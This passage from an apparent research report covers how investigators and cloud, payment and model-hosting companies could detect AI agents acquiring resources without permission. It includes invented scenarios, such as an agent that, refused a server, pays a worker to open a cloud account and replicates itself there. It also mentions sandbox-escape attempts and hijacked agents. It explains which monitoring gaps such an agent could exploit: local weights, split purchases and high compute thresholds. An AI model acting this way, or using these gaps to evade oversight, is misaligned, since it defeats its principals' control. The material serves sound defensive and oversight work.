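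The biggest gap in the evidence is whether agents had permission to hire. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the developer may not have known. If so, this would be the study's closest case to an agent hiring people on its own. The researchers had neither the developer's instructions nor the agent's log, which they would need to confirm it.

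### When a log contains a job post

Someone reviewing an agent's log is in a much better position than Mehta and Deshkumar were, because the log records what the principal asked for and what the agent did before posting.

| Question | Less concerning | More concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Who connected the agent to the marketplace? | The principal, before the task | The agent, during the task |
| Did the task need a person? | The work is physical or the principal asked for help | The agent had just failed a check meant for humans |
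| What will the agent have afterwards? | A photograph, a delivery, an answer | An account, a login, a key or a phone number |
| Who receives the result? | The principal, or a system the principal runs | An address or inbox the principal doesn't recognise |
| Who pays? | The principal's card, within a stated budget | A wallet or card the principal didn't provide |
| What did the agent tell the worker? | The real purpose | A false name or an invented reason |

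The settings file that connects the agent to the RentAHuman marketplace is a good place to start. The connection takes a short entry, and the file's history may show who added it. A principal who added the entry must have expected some hiring, though perhaps not this job. If the agent added the entry without being asked, it was looking for human help before it wrote the job post.

The reviewer should then read all the agent's job posts together, including cancelled ones. A request for a photograph of a shop is easy to explain, but several requests about the same person's movements are not. If a worker created an account, the reviewer should ask the worker which details they used and who else has the password, because cancelling the job leaves the account open.

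If the hire was unauthorised, the principal can cancel the post and revoke the agent's key. Payment may be more urgent. In one example in RentAHuman's documentation, the site releases the money automatically two days after the deadline unless the customer acts, and opening a dispute freezes the payment. The principal should use disputes carefully, since the worker may have done the job honestly for a customer who seemed genuine, and shouldn't go unpaid because the agent lacked permission.

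## Finding the same actions in provider and payment records

When an agent deals with several outside companies, each company records only its own dealings with the agent. An investigator has to know which company holds which records and how to tell that two records concern the same agent.

### Who holds what

| Record holder | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer or host | The account, API key, source address, time and size of each call, and sometimes the prompts and answers | Proof that a purchase went through, and any record at all if the agent runs downloaded weights |
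| Cloud provider | The account and credential, the type and number of chips, hours used, network traffic | What the program was for, and what the same customer rents elsewhere |
| Identity checker | The document, the face check, the result, and which company asked for it | Who used the account afterwards |
| Payment company | Payer, seller, amount, time, refused charges | Usually, what exactly the payer bought and who decided to buy it |
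| Cryptocurrency exchange | A verified customer, deposits, withdrawal addresses | Who controls the address that received the money |
| Hiring marketplace | Job text, messages, login method, payer | What the agent did with the worker's results |

The model host can have the fullest view of these six. The result of each action goes back to the model, so a host that logs prompts and answers may have the receipt for a server or a worker's reply. If a business customer has turned this logging off, the host has little more than times and amounts.

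Cloud companies hold more data than their invoices show. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, how the GPUs are networked, power draw and bandwidth. It rates monitoring based on these records as deployable today, because providers already use the data for billing and fraud detection. But each provider has this data only for its own machines, and nobody collects it for computers that customers own.

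An account can also be in the name of an intermediary rather than the principal. Many businesses use agents built into software they have bought. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the software vendor then holds the detailed records, while each client gets a filtered view of its own activity. The model host's customer is the vendor, so an investigator who starts with the host has to go through the vendor to reach the principal. Only the vendor could notice the same odd behaviour at several clients.

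Any of these records may disappear before anyone asks for them. Bollinger and colleagues found that published work describes the traces agents could leave, but not how long companies keep them. It therefore makes sense to ask every company to preserve its records before settling which ones it will hand over.

### One agent in four sets of records

Suppose a design firm has an agent that does research and buys stock photographs. The agent uses a hosted model with prompt logging turned off, and the firm pays for the model and the photographs with the same card. The agent asks for a second server, and the firm refuses. The agent then pays a worker to open a cloud account, rents a small server through it, and starts a second copy of its scaffolding on the server.

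| Time (UTC) | Record holder | What it records | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Hiring marketplace | A $25 job to open a cloud account using a particular email address, paid with the firm's card | The firm is short of staff |
| 10:04 and 12:51 | Payment company | $25 to the marketplace, then a $1 test charge from the cloud company | Two small business purchases |
| 12:50 and 13:30 | Cloud provider | A new account in the worker's name with that email address and the firm's card, then one small server | A contractor is using a client's card |
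| 13:42 | Model host | The firm's usual API key, now also in use from the new server's internet address | The firm has put an application online |

The marketplace's records show that a customer wanted a cloud account, but not what happened to the account afterward. The cloud provider can see the server but doesn't know that an agent arranged it. The payment company has records of both purchases and no reason to connect them. The model host can see that a second machine is using the key, but it would see the same thing if the firm had approved the server.

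The card is the one field that all four records share. Sellers usually keep only its last four digits and a token that stands in for the full number. Four digits are not enough to match the records, because a company with a million cards on file will have about a hundred with any given ending. The payment company can confirm that the charges came from the same card.

Two other fields would help link the records if the firm had paid the model host with a different card. The email address appears in both the job post and the cloud account, and the server's internet address appears in the records of both the cloud provider and the model host. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses from one customer to another, so the times in the two sets of records have to match too.

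Even a perfect match shows only that the records belong together, and an employee rather than the agent could have posted the job. The firm is best placed to find out who did, because its card statement lists both the marketplace and the cloud company, and it knows it refused the server. An investigator should usually ask the principal before the four companies, although the principal can't log in to an account in a stranger's name.

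Finding such matches without a known case to start from is much harder, because companies can't simply pool their customer lists. Egan and Heim (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023) note that US antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies tell each other. They see some hope in a statement by US authorities that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

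The marketplace and the cloud provider could use this technique to discover that they both have the agent's email address. If they compared their full customer lists, they would also find every honest customer they share. It would be more useful and less intrusive to compare short lists of accounts that each company already has a reason to examine.

### What an outsider could detect

Bollinger and colleagues wanted to know how much of this someone outside the companies could find. From their 14 interviews and the existing literature, they identified 12 observable traces of an AI system acting outside human control, and rated each for feasibility and for value in detection. They rated feasibility high for five traces, medium for six and low for one. These are the six most relevant to resource acquisition:

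| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of an AI disobeying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Leaked keys and other traces in public code | High | Medium |
| Network traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High |
| Habits in setting up servers, such as a preferred cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Activity that is continuous or too fast for a human | Medium | Low |
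| Unexpected outside connections, or replication across infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |

Replication is the only trace with a low feasibility rating. Investigators can link servers that run public websites by looking up which internet addresses a domain name has pointed to over time and by searching the public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. But the design firm's agent rented a server that only sends requests out. It needs no domain name or certificate, so it wouldn't appear in either source. The cloud provider's records would show it at once, which is why regulatory access changes the rating so much.

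The same study's summary lists this kind of tracing as one of three priorities and describes all three as possible with existing open-source methods, without help from AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with the low rating, which is more convincing because the study also finds that outsiders have little access to the network data they would need.

All the ratings are rough. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory, and they had no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control to test them on. They finished in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their infrastructure chapter draws on four of the interviews, and their behaviour chapter draws on three. They rate the feasibility of the timing of activity as medium in one table and low in another.

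Another of their proposed signs, that an agent might repair the flaw it used to break into a machine to keep others out, is also less distinctive than they suggest. They see no direct equivalent in human attacks, but criminals who hijack machines to mine cryptocurrency have done this for years. An unexplained repair is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that the intruder was an AI.

They are more cautious about money. They say published research on agents' financial activity is limited, and they treat finding out which payments an outsider could detect as a priority for future work.

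### Watching traffic to model hosts

Bollinger and colleagues put the most confidence in watching network traffic to the companies that host models. Their argument has four steps:

1. A frontier model needs more hardware than most people own.
2. A small number of companies therefore run these models for everyone else.
3. An agent that uses one of them has to send a request for every step of its reasoning.
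4. Each request goes to a known internet address, so whoever runs the network in between can see it.

One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Another expected it to become more useful because the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which would push more users towards hosted models.

The requests are encrypted, so a network operator can see their destination, time and volume but not their content. Huge numbers of ordinary programs contact the same addresses, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is not a reliable sign and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. The design firm's second server would not stand out, because many legitimate applications also run on a small server that calls a model all day.

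An interviewee who had worked in security detection said that years of attempts to flag unusual server behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that descriptions of known threats written by people had worked better. For agents that acquire resources, this approach would mean searching for specific combinations of actions, such as a new cloud account that starts using another customer's model key within an hour.

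The argument also depends on the agent using a hosted model. An agent that runs its own weights never contacts a model host. What remains depends on where it runs:

| Where the model runs | Model host's records | Cloud provider's records | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a host, called from a small server | Every call | One cheap machine | The model host |
| On rented GPUs, from downloaded weights | None | A GPU machine with a large bill | The cloud provider |
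| On hardware outside any cloud, from downloaded weights | None | None | The companies and people the agent deals with |

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fully local agent would leave almost no outside traces. They worry less about this because several interviewees thought local models were too weak to matter. A software engineer said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart".

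That answers only part of the objection. An agent with money can rent a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, which is far more powerful than a home computer. Small models can also close some of the gap with larger ones by using more compute for each answer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The technique has limits, but it makes it unwise to rely for long on local models being weak.

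Downloaded models may also be more likely to misbehave. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 modified open models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. These figures cover only requests from people, so they don't show how often such a model would acquire resources unasked.

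Monitoring traffic to model hosts is therefore useful only for agents that call a hosted model. If an agent runs its own weights on rented GPUs, the cloud provider has the best record. If it runs on hardware outside any cloud, the only external evidence may be a report from someone who dealt with it. Bollinger and colleagues note that public AI incident databases accept such reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.

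### Customer checks for cloud compute

Cloud companies could run KYC checks on their customers, as banks do. Egan and Heim worked out how in October 2023, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer before renting out advanced chips. Under their proposal:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of computing operations.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours, which it already bills for, into operations.
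3. The provider's system gives warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
4. Before the customer crosses it, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, checks them against official registers and asks what the computing is for.
5. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile, and cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check.

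Egan and Heim are mainly concerned with foreign militaries and developers of dangerous models, but in a footnote they also imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They argue that checking that every customer is a real legal entity would help prevent this.

Checking company registers would help against an agent that invents a company, because the company would not be in any register. Like other identity checks, it would do little about an agent that uses its principal's account. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that similar checks on chip buyers screen a customer before the sale but can't monitor it afterwards. Identity checks on account holders have a related weakness, because an agent may start misusing an account long after its principal opened it.

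Two of their other proposals are better suited to detecting agents. A provider can check whether a customer's computing use fits the customer's business, and independent auditors can check how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the first as low in effectiveness, because a determined buyer can set up a company with a plausible business. The check may work better for an agent using its principal's account, because the agent can't choose the principal's business. If a design firm suddenly rented large GPU machines, for example, the provider would have reason to at least call the firm.

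### Privacy and split purchases

One objection to these checks is privacy. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's code or data. This is a good answer for the counting, but the identity check also collects owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identification numbers. Providing these is a much larger burden for everybody who rents a server for an afternoon than for a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training. Goemans and colleagues note that critics have called such checks incompatible with privacy rules.

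The provider also can't easily verify the customer's stated purpose for the computing. Some cloud services are built so that even the provider can't read what is running. Goemans and colleagues consider automated monitoring of content and of computing patterns, and find serious obstacles to both. Content monitoring is hardest when customers rent hardware to run their own models, a case that monitoring model hosts already misses. Pattern monitoring may not catch a burst of computing because it may not be unusual enough to notice.

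They think the methods are more promising in combination. If a content filter flagged an account just as its computing use jumped, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. If providers used this approach to detect agents, that exception would protect customers who rent GPUs for ordinary reasons, but it would also protect an agent hiding behind such a customer.

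The other objection is that customers can split their purchases. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones. Egan and Heim expect compute customers to do the same. Ansari adds that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries, each of which sees only its own share.

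Egan and Heim find it somewhat reassuring that large models train best on thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which makes splitting up the training less efficient. But copies of an agent can run on separate machines without fast links between them. An agent that spread across providers because it took whatever compute it could get would look like a split purchase, even if no one had planned one.

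Classifying the work doesn't solve this either. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But they were tested in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. More importantly, they are designed to detect training, and an agent that runs downloaded weights is using a model that is already trained.

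### What the law now requires

An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who opens accounts with them, as a measure against cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports on very large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but Ansari still considers it a useful precedent because it showed that a government could administer such rules.

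The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, and regulators rely on the developer's own figures.

The newest US rule deals directly with rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. In July, export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

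Under the main test described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

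The rule also requires a data centre to get permission if it starts to provide this kind of access after the chips arrive, and linked data centres count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already providing access above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

According to Jones Day, the rule requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, and to treat it as a warning sign if the data centre can't or won't answer. National Law Review adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers. A related rule from January 2026 similarly includes safeguards on customers and remote access among its conditions for case-by-case review of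 some chip exports to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The November rule may not last in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed a new law.

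The rule also slightly helps investigators looking for agents, because more data centres abroad should now know who owns their large customers and could answer questions about them. But the rule is about a customer's nationality and does not generally require data centres to identify everyone who rents a machine. For example, an agent that rented a thousand GPUs through a British principal's account would raise no concern under it.

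### Why small deployments fall below the thresholds

These thresholds are also far too high to catch a single agent. A provider can estimate the computing that a customer has used with one formula:

total operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains the two units that compute rules use: FLOP, the number of calculations in a whole training run, and FLOPS, the number the hardware can do each second. A chip's peak speed is the most calculations it can do in a second, and its utilisation is the share of that speed it actually reaches.

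Take an agent that rents one machine with eight modern GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so in one day the machine performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 8 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 operations

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations, which is about 360,000 times as much.

| Threshold | What it measures | The eight-chip machine |
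|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110, now revoked) | Total used to train a model | Would take about 990 years |
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | Total used to train a model | Would take about 99 years |
| 10^20 operations a second (Executive Order 14110) | Peak speed of a cluster | Is 12,500 times slower |
| 12 million units of processing performance (US rule of November 2026) | Computing power that restricted companies can reach | Has about 1% of it |

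The last row uses TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The result hardly depends on the assumed utilisation, which a provider may not know. The provider does know the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and the peak speed from the manufacturer. Even at 100% utilisation, the machine would perform about 6.9 × 10^20 operations a day and need almost 400 years to reach 10^26. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, with the threshold at 10^26 and 40% utilisation, the warning at 50% of the threshold would come after nearly 500 years.

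Rules built to catch large training runs would therefore miss a small rented deployment. This is partly by design, since Egan and Heim focused on building powerful models and excluded the computing needed to run them from their proposal. They expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold. A self-supporting agent would be in the lower group, along with nearly everyone else.

A large population of agents could eventually cross the threshold, since a thousand such machines running for a year would together perform about 10^26 operations. A provider would notice only if it counted them as one customer, and if the machines were spread over ten providers, each would see about a tenth of the total. An agent that uses a hosted model rents only a small server, so it would be even further from any threshold.

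To catch the eight-chip machine on its first day, a government would have to lower the threshold to below 2.8 × 10^20 operations. Every customer who rented a similar machine for a day would then cross it too. Egan and Heim reject a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would produce too much information to be useful and put a heavy burden on the industry.

They do mention a lighter alternative, in which all cloud customers would go through a simple identity check and only the largest would be fully investigated. The simple check is the one that matters for a small deployment, because it would give the provider a name and a way to reach a person. In the design firm's case, that person would be the worker, who could say who had asked for the account. The provider would have a reason to call only if it also compared the name on the account with the name on the card.

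## False alarms and alert thresholds

A cloud company that compared the names on its accounts with the names on its payment cards would find many mismatches, nearly all with ordinary explanations, such as an assistant paying with a manager's card. Searching a whole customer base for unexpected compute launches, new wallets or odd job posts would also turn up mostly innocent cases. Opening an account is much weaker evidence at a provider, where large numbers of agents do so with permission, than in a sandbox where nobody asked the agent to open one.

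### What ordinary agents do

Most figures on agent traffic come from companies that sell tools for detecting or managing agents. These vendors see a lot of real traffic, but they decide for themselves what counts as legitimate, and they profit when customers worry about agents.

*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a report by the vendor Arkose Labs on the third quarter of 2026. Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions disclosed no verified identity, so a missing identity is almost no help in judging whether an agent has permission. Risky-looking behaviour is also of little help. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by Instinct, a consumer agent, as medium or high risk because Instinct uses techniques common among attackers, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack.

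Agents also get through checks meant for people. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes traffic that another vendor, Cequence, found at a telecom carrier. The agents signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while appearing to be an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update exposed them because about 98% of this traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

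A data-centre address is also a poor sign that an agent is acquiring resources on its own. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud. In a sample that the vendor DataDome examined, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

The figure closest to provisioning comes from Databricks, which owns the database host Neon. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that agents' share of new Neon databases rose from 0.1% to 80%. Limiting a search to databases created by agents would therefore once have excluded 99.9% of new databases, but would now exclude only 20%.

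Banks have similar trouble. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major US banks were finding third-party agents in customers' accounts and that many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's actions. One executive described struggling to tell authorised agents from rogue ones. The report relies heavily on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

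"Unauthorised" can mean against the bank's rules or without the principal's permission. A customer who gives an agent a bank password usually breaks the bank's rules, but the agent still has its principal's permission. Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were largely following users' instructions. Exceptions included an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. An alert on every agent login would therefore mostly flag activity that users had permitted.

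Counts of blocked agents are an unreliable base rate. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Charles Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That count covers only agents Schwab recognised and includes agents working for willing customers.

### Ten accounts in a million

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000,000 accounts, and agents acting without permission control 10 of them. All the numbers here are invented. The company's launch alert fires when an account starts a much larger machine than it has rented before. It catches 90% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. A second alert, the card alert, fires when the name on the card doesn't match the name on the account. It also catches 90% of the rogue accounts, but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

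| | Rogue accounts | Lawful accounts | Share that is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Launch alert fires | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Launch alert and card alert both fire | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |

Fewer than 1% of the launch alerts are real, although the alert is wrong about only one lawful account in a thousand. The reason is that lawful accounts outnumber rogue ones by about 100,000 to one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI models, gives the general formula:

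share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of rogue accounts the alert catches, and *f* is the share of lawful accounts it wrongly flags.

The card alert would be nearly useless by itself, since it would flag about 10,000 lawful accounts to catch nine rogue ones. It works well as a second test because it removes 99% of the false launch alerts and only 10% of the true ones. If the company requires both alerts, it misses 1.9 rogue accounts on average instead of one.

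Tests of real detectors show the same effect. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that check an agent's tool calls for signs of hijacking, in which text planted by an attacker redirects the agent. One detector looked good on the usual measure, scoring a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

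Abbasi and colleagues also checked eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A provider can't expect the same precision from a detector when real cases are thousands of times rarer. The seven screening rules for job posts benefited from a similarly high share of abusive posts.

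### When two signs share a cause

The 45% in the example depends on the two alerts being independent, meaning that a lawful account that sets off one is no more likely than lawful accounts in general to set off the other. Many pairs of signs don't meet this condition.

Suppose the company replaces the card alert with a key alert, which fires when an account creates new credentials soon after a launch. The key alert has the same error rates across all accounts, 90% and about 1%. But some customers use a deployment agent, which puts new versions of software online. A busy one starts large machines and creates credentials for them as part of its job, so it often sets off both alerts. If the key alert fires for 80% of the deployment agents that the launch alert has flagged, and for 1% of the other flagged lawful accounts, the result depends on how many false launch alerts come from deployment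 agents:

| False launch alerts caused by deployment agents | False alerts left after the key alert | Share of remaining alerts that is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 89 | 8% |
| 50% | 405 | 2% |
| All | 800 | 1% |

Even a small group of busy agents removes most of the benefit. If deployment agents caused all the false launch alerts, the key alert would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1.0% and would make the company miss another rogue account.

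The company could easily miss this problem if it measured the key alert on a random sample of lawful accounts. Deployment agents are a tiny part of the customer base, so it would still find a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It has to measure the key alert among accounts that the launch alert has already flagged.

Abbasi and colleagues measured something close to this by testing the detector described above on both ordinary harmless sessions and hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With 2% of sessions hijacked, 11.7% of its alerts would be real if all harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

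A second sign should have different innocent explanations from the first. A large launch, a jump in network traffic and a higher bill all reflect the same heavy computer use, so a reviewer should count them roughly as one sign. The DN42 agent would have produced all three with its operator's permission. A mismatched name on a payment card is more useful, because running a lot of software doesn't change the name on a card. Asking the principal whether they authorized the activity is better still, provided that a person answers.

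The sequence of actions can also help distinguish malicious agents from legitimate ones. *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, an industry-written article from ASIS International, concluded that the two have identical technical characteristics, but their actions can differ. In one week, Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace by software using the name of a popular consumer agent. Attackers were trying stolen passwords, so every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, a pattern that customers' errands would not produce.

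### The same sum in an evaluation

Suppose, in another invented example, that an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times on tasks that require no purchases, and the agent buys something outside its written limits in 10 runs. An alert with the same error rates as the launch alert would catch nine of those runs and wrongly flag about one of the other 990. About 90% of the alerts would be real, compared with 0.9% at the cloud company, because the base rate is 1% instead of 0.001%.

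A base rate of 1% is not unreasonably high, since agents took the shortcut in about 5% of runs when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made it available. The conclusion also holds at a much lower rate. If only one run in 1,000 contained an unrequested purchase, nearly half the alerts would still be real. At one in 10,000, about 8% would be real, but the evaluator would have only about 11 alerts to read for every 10,000 runs.

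The false-alarm rate should also be lower in a sandbox, because no other customers are using the simulated provider and the evaluator knows which purchases the task allows. This rules out most of the innocent explanations that a cloud company has to consider.

A single alert merits review in these conditions because it is fairly likely to be real and is easy to check. The reviewer has the complete log and can work through the four questions about permission, need, control and reporting without contacting anyone outside, and pausing the run harms no customer.

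False alarms are harder to manage for the largest developers because they run so many tests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small failure rate can produce tens of thousands of incidents. In 300,000 runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 300 false alerts. A developer might review completed purchases first and failed searches later, but it should still keep records of them all.

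In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. It couldn't complete the task any other way, so the base rate in routine work is probably lower.

### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors score each case and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes false alarms on safe cases from missed detections of unsafe ones. A more sensitive threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

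Catching the last few rogue accounts can mean many more false alerts. Suppose the cloud company makes its launch alert more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of rogue accounts instead of 90% but wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones instead of 0.1%. On average, the company catches 0.9 more rogue accounts and gets about 9,000 more false alerts.

Staff time is one limit on how sensitive alerts can be. At 20 minutes per alert, the original 1,009 alerts would take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work, and the more sensitive version would take more than a year and a half. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold based on the number of alerts a team can handle. With its detector set to flag 10% of successful runs, only 25% of alerts would be real failures if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. Choosing the threshold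 this way is practical, but it bases the threshold on the size of the team rather than the danger. If agent traffic tripled and the team stayed the same size, the company would have to accept more missed cases.

The costs of the two errors give a better starting point. Let *p* be the probability that an account is rogue, *M* the damage if the company leaves a rogue account alone, and *F* the cost of freezing a lawful one. If a freeze prevents all the damage, it is worthwhile on average when:

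*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose *M* is $50,000 and *F* is $500, so the break-even probability is about 1%. Freezing every account that sets off the launch alert would prevent about $450,000 of damage but cost lawful customers about $500,000. It would be better to wait until the independent card alert also fires, which would prevent about $405,000 of damage and cost those customers about $5,000.

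The weakness of this method is that nobody can estimate *M* well for an agent acting alone. If a missed account could cost $5 million, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%, and the company could justify freezing every account on the launch alert alone. Anyone who imagines a terrible enough outcome can justify almost any threshold this way. A more defensible estimate would count only the additional damage an agent could do between this alert and the provider's next chance to stop it.

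When a provider freezes a lawful account by mistake, the customer bears part of the loss. The customer's website may go offline, and a small business may lose more than the provider earns from it in a year. The provider also loses some revenue. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey by Darwinium, a vendor of fraud-prevention tools, in which organisations that blocked legitimate bots estimated that this cost them about $3 million a year on average. The figure is based on the organisations' own estimates, and Darwinium sells a way to avoid the loss.

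A quick appeal lowers the cost of a false alarm. If the company could restore a wrongly frozen account within the hour, cutting *F* from $500 to $50, the break-even probability would fall from about 1% to 0.1%. Mills reports that banks are already preparing ways to secure customers' accounts quickly after an incident, or to restore access to them.

### Responses short of a freeze

A company doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alert and freezing the account. It can match the response to the strength of the evidence:

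| Evidence | Reasonable response | Cost to a lawful customer |
|---|---|---|
| One sign with many innocent causes | Preserve the records and keep watching | Almost none |
| One unusual request for much more compute | Hold that request until the account holder confirms it | A short delay |
| Two signs with different innocent causes | Hold new machines, credentials and payment methods, leave existing machines running, and have a person review the account | Some new work stops |
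| The principal denies approving the action, or a log shows that the agent exceeded its authority | Suspend the agent's credentials, and freeze the account if that is not enough | The agent's work stops, and possibly everything else |

Asking the account holder is especially useful because the answer is new evidence. If 1,000 lawful customers each take two minutes to confirm a launch, they spend about 33 hours in total, whereas freezing all their accounts for a day would deny them 24,000 hours of account access.

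Vendors now sell systems that work this way. Arkose lets a business allow, monitor or block agents at each step of a transaction, and plans to add an option to require human confirmation for sensitive steps, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents* describes a Socure product that gives a confidence score with reasons instead of a yes or no. One argument for a score is that a person and an agent can take turns controlling the same session. Socure reports near-perfect identification of some named consumer agents, but only in its own laboratory tests.

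A spending cap is another option between permission and refusal, and it limits the damage from any one mistake. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* describes an approach in which a bank lets an agent that seems to have good intentions spend up to $100.

Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes in who controls an account. A cloud company following this advice would add checks for quota increases, new payment methods and new administrator credentials, but not for reading price lists.

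The company also has to review its thresholds as ordinary behaviour changes. In Cequence's data, visits in which established agents signed in, booked, bought, paid or managed an account grew by 240% between May and November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. An alert on every such visit would have fired 3.4 times as often in November as in May, even if misconduct had not risen. The share of agent visits ending in a purchase also rose from its normal 0.2% to 3% during early holiday deals.

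### Why the real error rates are unknown

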